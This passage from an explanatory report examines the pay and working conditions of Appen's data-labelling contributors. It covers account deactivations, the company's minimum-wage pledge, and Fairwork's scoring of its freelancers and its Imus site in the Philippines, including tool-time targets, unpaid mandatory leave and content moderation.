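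In September 2024 Alejandra earned $30 in one day, the most she was allowed, and the next morning she found her account on a client's platform deactivated. An automated email said Appen could suspend people who worked from another country, hid their location or did poor work. Alejandra said she had done none of these things and that her quality score was between 90% and 95%. Two months later, support told her that it was investigating, but after four months she still had no explanation.

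In a closed Facebook group, she found people from Venezuela, Colombia, Brazil, Indonesia, Sri Lanka, Nigeria and the Middle East with similar complaints. Some said Appen hadn't paid them since the move, and others said it had removed them from projects without explanation. The posts don't show how many people had these problems, but they suggest the fault wasn't limited to Alejandra's account.

### Testing the minimum-wage pledge

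Appen promises to pay contributors "above minimum wage for their region". In a statement of 11 April 2025, Appen (2025) listed this among the principles of its Crowd Code of Ethics, which also covers wellbeing, inclusion, privacy and communication. The company said it also considered local living costs and platform fees "to the best of our ability".

A basic salary of about $300 a month works out to roughly $1.44 an hour over a 48-hour week, the legal maximum in Peru. The bottom of Alejandra's target range was about a quarter below that, and on her worst days she earned far less. As with Fuentes, unpaid time could explain the gap between the pledge and her earnings, since her hours included training and probably some waiting.

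Appen gave a more specific figure in June 2025, when 7 News (2025), in *ChatGPT, Google, Meta and Amazon*, reported allegations by data labellers in Nairobi. Appen told the Australian broadcaster that it consistently applied a base rate of at least $2.00 an hour across projects in Kenya, against a legal minimum of $0.73. When the journalists asked how it could guarantee an hourly rate for work paid by the task, Appen could not clarify.

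A Kenyan worker earning $2.00 per paid hour would fall below the legal minimum wage if each paid hour came with more than about an hour and three-quarters of unpaid time. The worker in Wired's earlier example spent four or five unpaid hours for each paid one. Appen has not published a figure for its contributors' unpaid time.

The pledge also gives better-paid contributors little protection against cuts. In Capital Brief's *'Slap in the face': Appen accused of slashing pay rates for contractors*, workers accused the company of reducing rates by up to 90%. A translator in North Africa described a fall from $24 an hour to $3, a cut of 87.5%, but $3 is probably still above the legal minimum in the translator's country.

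### Photographs of children and unnamed clients

The workers in Nairobi also said that Appen had asked them for photographs of children in exchange for a few cents. Appen replied that it required contributors to give informed consent on projects involving images. 7 News asked whether that consent was written or verbal but got no further information. Consent from the contributor would not show that a parent had agreed to the use of a child's picture.

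Appen said it deleted the data after delivering it to the client, who owned the copyright, and that confidentiality agreements prevented it from naming clients. Contributors therefore cannot tell from Appen's deletion of the pictures what the client does with them.

Some workers were frustrated by the minimum amounts they had to earn before withdrawing money. Appen said that payment companies set these limits and that it charged no fees for transfers or currency conversion. It was looking for providers with lower limits.

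Appen also rejected an allegation that it had locked a worker out of his account for helping the journalists. It listed the dates on which he had logged in to CrowdGen, including six days in March 2025 and then 30 May. The logins show that he had access on those days but don't rule out a lockout between 25 March and 30 May, though he may not have tried to log in during that time.

Secrecy about clients can also stop people from refusing work they object to. Pulitzer Center's *Gig Workers in Africa Have Been Helping the US Military* (2026), an investigation by the Bureau of Investigative Journalism, found $17 million in contracts that American military agencies awarded to Appen between 2005 and 2020. Two of the contracts mentioned Somali, including one for a database of telephone conversations and transcripts used to build speech recognition.

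Ismail, who had left Somalia as a child, transcribed Somali recordings for Appen at various times between 2015 and 2018 while living in Kakuma, a refugee camp in Kenya. He thought the pay was good, but he didn't know who the client was, and the platform hid even the project manager's name. He and his friends used to ask one another what the recordings were for. The reporters could not determine whether his work went to the military, and Appen did not respond to their requests for comment.

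### The freelance rating: 3 out of 10

Fairwork scored the 16 platforms on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, awarding up to two points for each. It used company documents, evidence from managers and a survey of 776 workers across the platforms. Appen came eighth. Scale AI's Remotasks scored 2 and Amazon Mechanical Turk scored 0, while the three highest-rated platforms each scored 8.

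Appen won both points for conditions, one for managing the supply of work and the other for reducing health and safety risks. It also won a point for representation, because its modern slavery policy recognises freedom of association.

The point for managing the supply of work is hard to reconcile with Alejandra's experience. Fairwork awarded it for measures to improve job availability and limit unpaid work, but also wrote that such measures had done little to reduce the fierce competition on the largest platforms. A platform can therefore earn the point while many of its workers still spend hours waiting for tasks.

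Appen gave Fairwork evidence of a minimum-wage policy but got no point for it. Fairwork awards its second pay point, for meeting the minimum wage, only to platforms that have earned the first, for paying workers on time and for all completed work. It did not find enough evidence to give Appen the first point. The missing second point therefore doesn't show that Appen's freelancers earned less than the minimum wage. Fairwork also treats any missing point as a lack of proof, so a company that misses a point may still meet the standard.

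Appen told Fairwork that it was replacing separate qualification tests for each project with tests that qualify people for a level of difficulty, which should reduce the number of unpaid tests. It also said it would pay for some training for people who had qualified at a level but were struggling to find work. Both changes would ease burdens that now fall on contributors, but Fairwork reported them as still under way, so it could not yet measure their effect.

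Fairwork revised its criteria for online platforms in 2024, so its scores from 2023 and earlier are not directly comparable with Appen's score of 3 in 2025.

### How Fairwork studied Imus

Appen agreed in June 2024 to let Fairwork assess its Imus site, where workers' tasks range from labelling pictures of shoes to moderating explicit material. Researchers visited in November. By early February 2025, they had valid survey responses from 129 of the roughly 1,400 data workers, or about 9%. They also interviewed 14 workers for about an hour each. The report came out in December 2025.

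The researchers handed out flyers, and Appen emailed the invitation to all workers. Fairwork kept the answers confidential and paid participants more than the local living wage for their time. It did not try to build a representative sample. Workers with complaints may have been more likely to take part, while others may have avoided a survey their employer had advertised. The percentages are therefore not reliable estimates for the whole site.

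| Principle | Freelancers | Imus employees |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | 0 | 1 |
| Conditions | 2 | 0 |
| Contracts | 0 | 0 |
| Management | 0 | 2 |
| Representation | 1 | 1 |
| Total out of 10 | 3 | 4 |

Fairwork used different criteria for the two groups, so the table doesn't show that freelancers had better conditions than employees. For example, the Imus workers' employer had to provide paid leave to get full marks for conditions, but the freelance criteria did not cover leave.

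### Pay and the living wage

Data workers at Imus earned a fixed ₱16,222.73 a month before tax, or about $278, including allowances for rice, laundry and clothing. According to Fairwork, that came to ₱743 a day, or about $1.59 an hour for an eight-hour day. Basic pay without the allowances was ₱643.96 a day, 15% above the regional minimum wage of ₱560. Appen generally paid on time and in full, and Fairwork awarded it the first point for pay.

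It did not win the second, for paying a living wage. Fairwork used a living-wage estimate of ₱1,146 a day for February 2025 from the IBON Foundation, a Philippine research organisation. Pay at Imus was 65% of that. Philippine law also requires employers to pay a "13th-month" salary, worth at least a twelfth of the year's basic pay. Spread over the year, this would bring the workers' pay to about 70% of IBON's estimate.

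Appen's managers argued that IBON's figure should apply to a family's combined income. IBON advised Fairwork to apply it to each worker, because nobody could estimate how many people in each family had jobs. Appen had some grounds, since IBON publishes the figure as a "family living wage". Two people on Imus wages would together earn ₱1,486 a day, well above that figure. But a parent who was the only earner would earn far less than it, and Appen pays the same wage whether or not anyone else in the household works.

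In the survey, 36% of respondents said they worried most of the time about covering their living costs, and 21% said they always did. Only 5% said they never did. One parent told the researchers that the wage didn't cover the family's bills and that a second job was necessary.

### Eight hours of "tool time"

Some projects measured "tool time", the time a worker spent submitting tasks. After two minutes without activity, the software began counting idle time. Workers on these projects had to log eight hours of active time a day.

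Management said workers had two paid 15-minute breaks and an unpaid hour for lunch. But survey respondents said they needed a team leader's approval for the paid breaks, and that on certain projects the breaks depended on completing the full eight hours. Workers who took the half hour of breaks during an eight-hour shift would have to stay late to reach eight hours of active time, or miss the target.

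Marites, a 34-year-old who tagged items in thousands of images a day, said she and her colleagues asked other annotators to click their mouse for them when they went to the toilet. Carlos, 37, said managers expected people who missed their tool time to work overtime, even if a power cut was the cause. He said one colleague got a warning for resting his eyes. Fairwork changed both workers' names.

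One in five survey respondents struggled to meet their targets and faced reprimands when they missed them. Repeated failure could lead to a performance improvement programme, then warnings and dismissal. Workers also reported headaches, blurred vision and back pain. Appen gave them free access to a nurse and a physiotherapist and adjusted workplaces. These measures may relieve the symptoms without changing the pace of work.

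Philippine law entitled workers to five days of paid leave a year only after one year of service, and Appen gave newer staff no paid time off. Workers said they made up for sick days by working on their rest days. Carlos had to do the same after taking leave for a family emergency.

### Mandatory time off

The Imus workers' project contracts had no end date but listed conditions under which the project would end. When a project finished, Appen put the whole team on "mandatory time off", which meant staying at home without pay or benefits until another project could take them. If a client sent less work, Appen put only part of the team on leave. Workers told Fairwork that they could not see how the company chose whom to put on leave.

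Management said the unpaid leave usually lasted no more than a week and gave workers flexibility. A week without pay would cost a worker about ₱3,700, or 23% of the monthly wage. Marites said she had gone months without pay. Both accounts could be true if her case was unusual, but Fairwork does not report how often people had to take leave or how long it typically lasted.

Appen said it tried to transfer people to new projects but couldn't guarantee them a place. Workers therefore bore much of the risk that a client would leave, as Google had when it stopped using Appen's American raters. Fear of losing a client also made it harder to object to the workload. One worker said managers always answered objections with "The client is the client; they pay us."

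Nearly half of the survey respondents had been at Appen for three years or more, yet the company did not offer them permanent contracts. Appen evidently needed many of them long term, so the temporary nature of individual projects only partly explains why it kept them on project contracts.

### Content moderation

Some Imus workers moderated explicit material. One told Fairwork that graphic content had come to seem normal after daily exposure, and that it came back to mind in dreams, during conversations and while doing chores. Another said the company provided support and people got used to the work, but they still remembered the images when off duty.

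In November 2024 Appen started a wellness programme for moderators, with ten extra days of paid leave a year, a compulsory mental health seminar and counselling. A tool let moderators blur images, but they had to remove the blur if they couldn't judge the content otherwise. Moderators did 20 sample tasks before they started. They could ask to move to another project, though many felt they had little choice but to take the work available.

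Counselling was available around the clock and continued for two weeks after a worker left. UNI Global Union, an international federation of service workers' unions, recommends that it continue for at least 24 months.

In April 2025, five months after the programme began, Appen answered a letter from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, which asks companies to respond to allegations of abuse. The letter concerned moderators for social media platforms in Europe, where workers and researchers had described burnout, surveillance, pressure on migrants and, in the worst cases, suicide. The centre had contacted Appen because an article named it as one of the three biggest companies in the European industry. Appen replied that it "does not engage in this type of content moderation work".

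Appen's denial was about that kind of work in Europe, so the moderation at Imus does not disprove it. Appen also said in the statement that sensitive content came up "in rare cases", and that it offered workers project rotation or the chance to opt out. The moderators at Imus handled such content daily, though it may be rare across a company with a million registered contributors. The right to opt out was also less useful to people who feared they would have no other project.

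### The 15 changes

Appen's Philippine managers made 15 changes during the assessment. Nine concerned content moderators and included the parts of the wellness programme, psychological assessments, check-ins three times a year and a standard procedure for explaining the risks and getting consent. Fairwork welcomed these measures but still gave Appen no points for conditions, partly because the pressure to meet targets remained.

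Five other changes dealt with management. Appen gave workers five working days to appeal against a dismissal and a written procedure for contesting quality audits. It added information about workers' rights and harassment to the material for new staff. It removed a clause in its privacy notice that allowed it to collect data on trade union membership. In March 2025 it stopped using Time Doctor, software that could monitor workers' screens.

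The last change was an Engagement Forum, where workers meet monthly on paid time and elect their own leaders each year. It earned Appen a point for representation, but it is not a union and does not negotiate pay. Appen also won both points for management, and several interviewees described their managers as supportive. But Carlos said he had seen people lose their jobs after complaining. The forum and the appeals process can help in such cases only if workers feel safe using them.

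None of the 15 changes raised basic pay, ended tool-time targets or stopped mandatory time off. Appen's managers told Fairwork that permanent contracts for long-serving staff and paid leave from the start of employment were key near-term goals, but the company had introduced neither by the time Fairwork finalised its score in October 2025.
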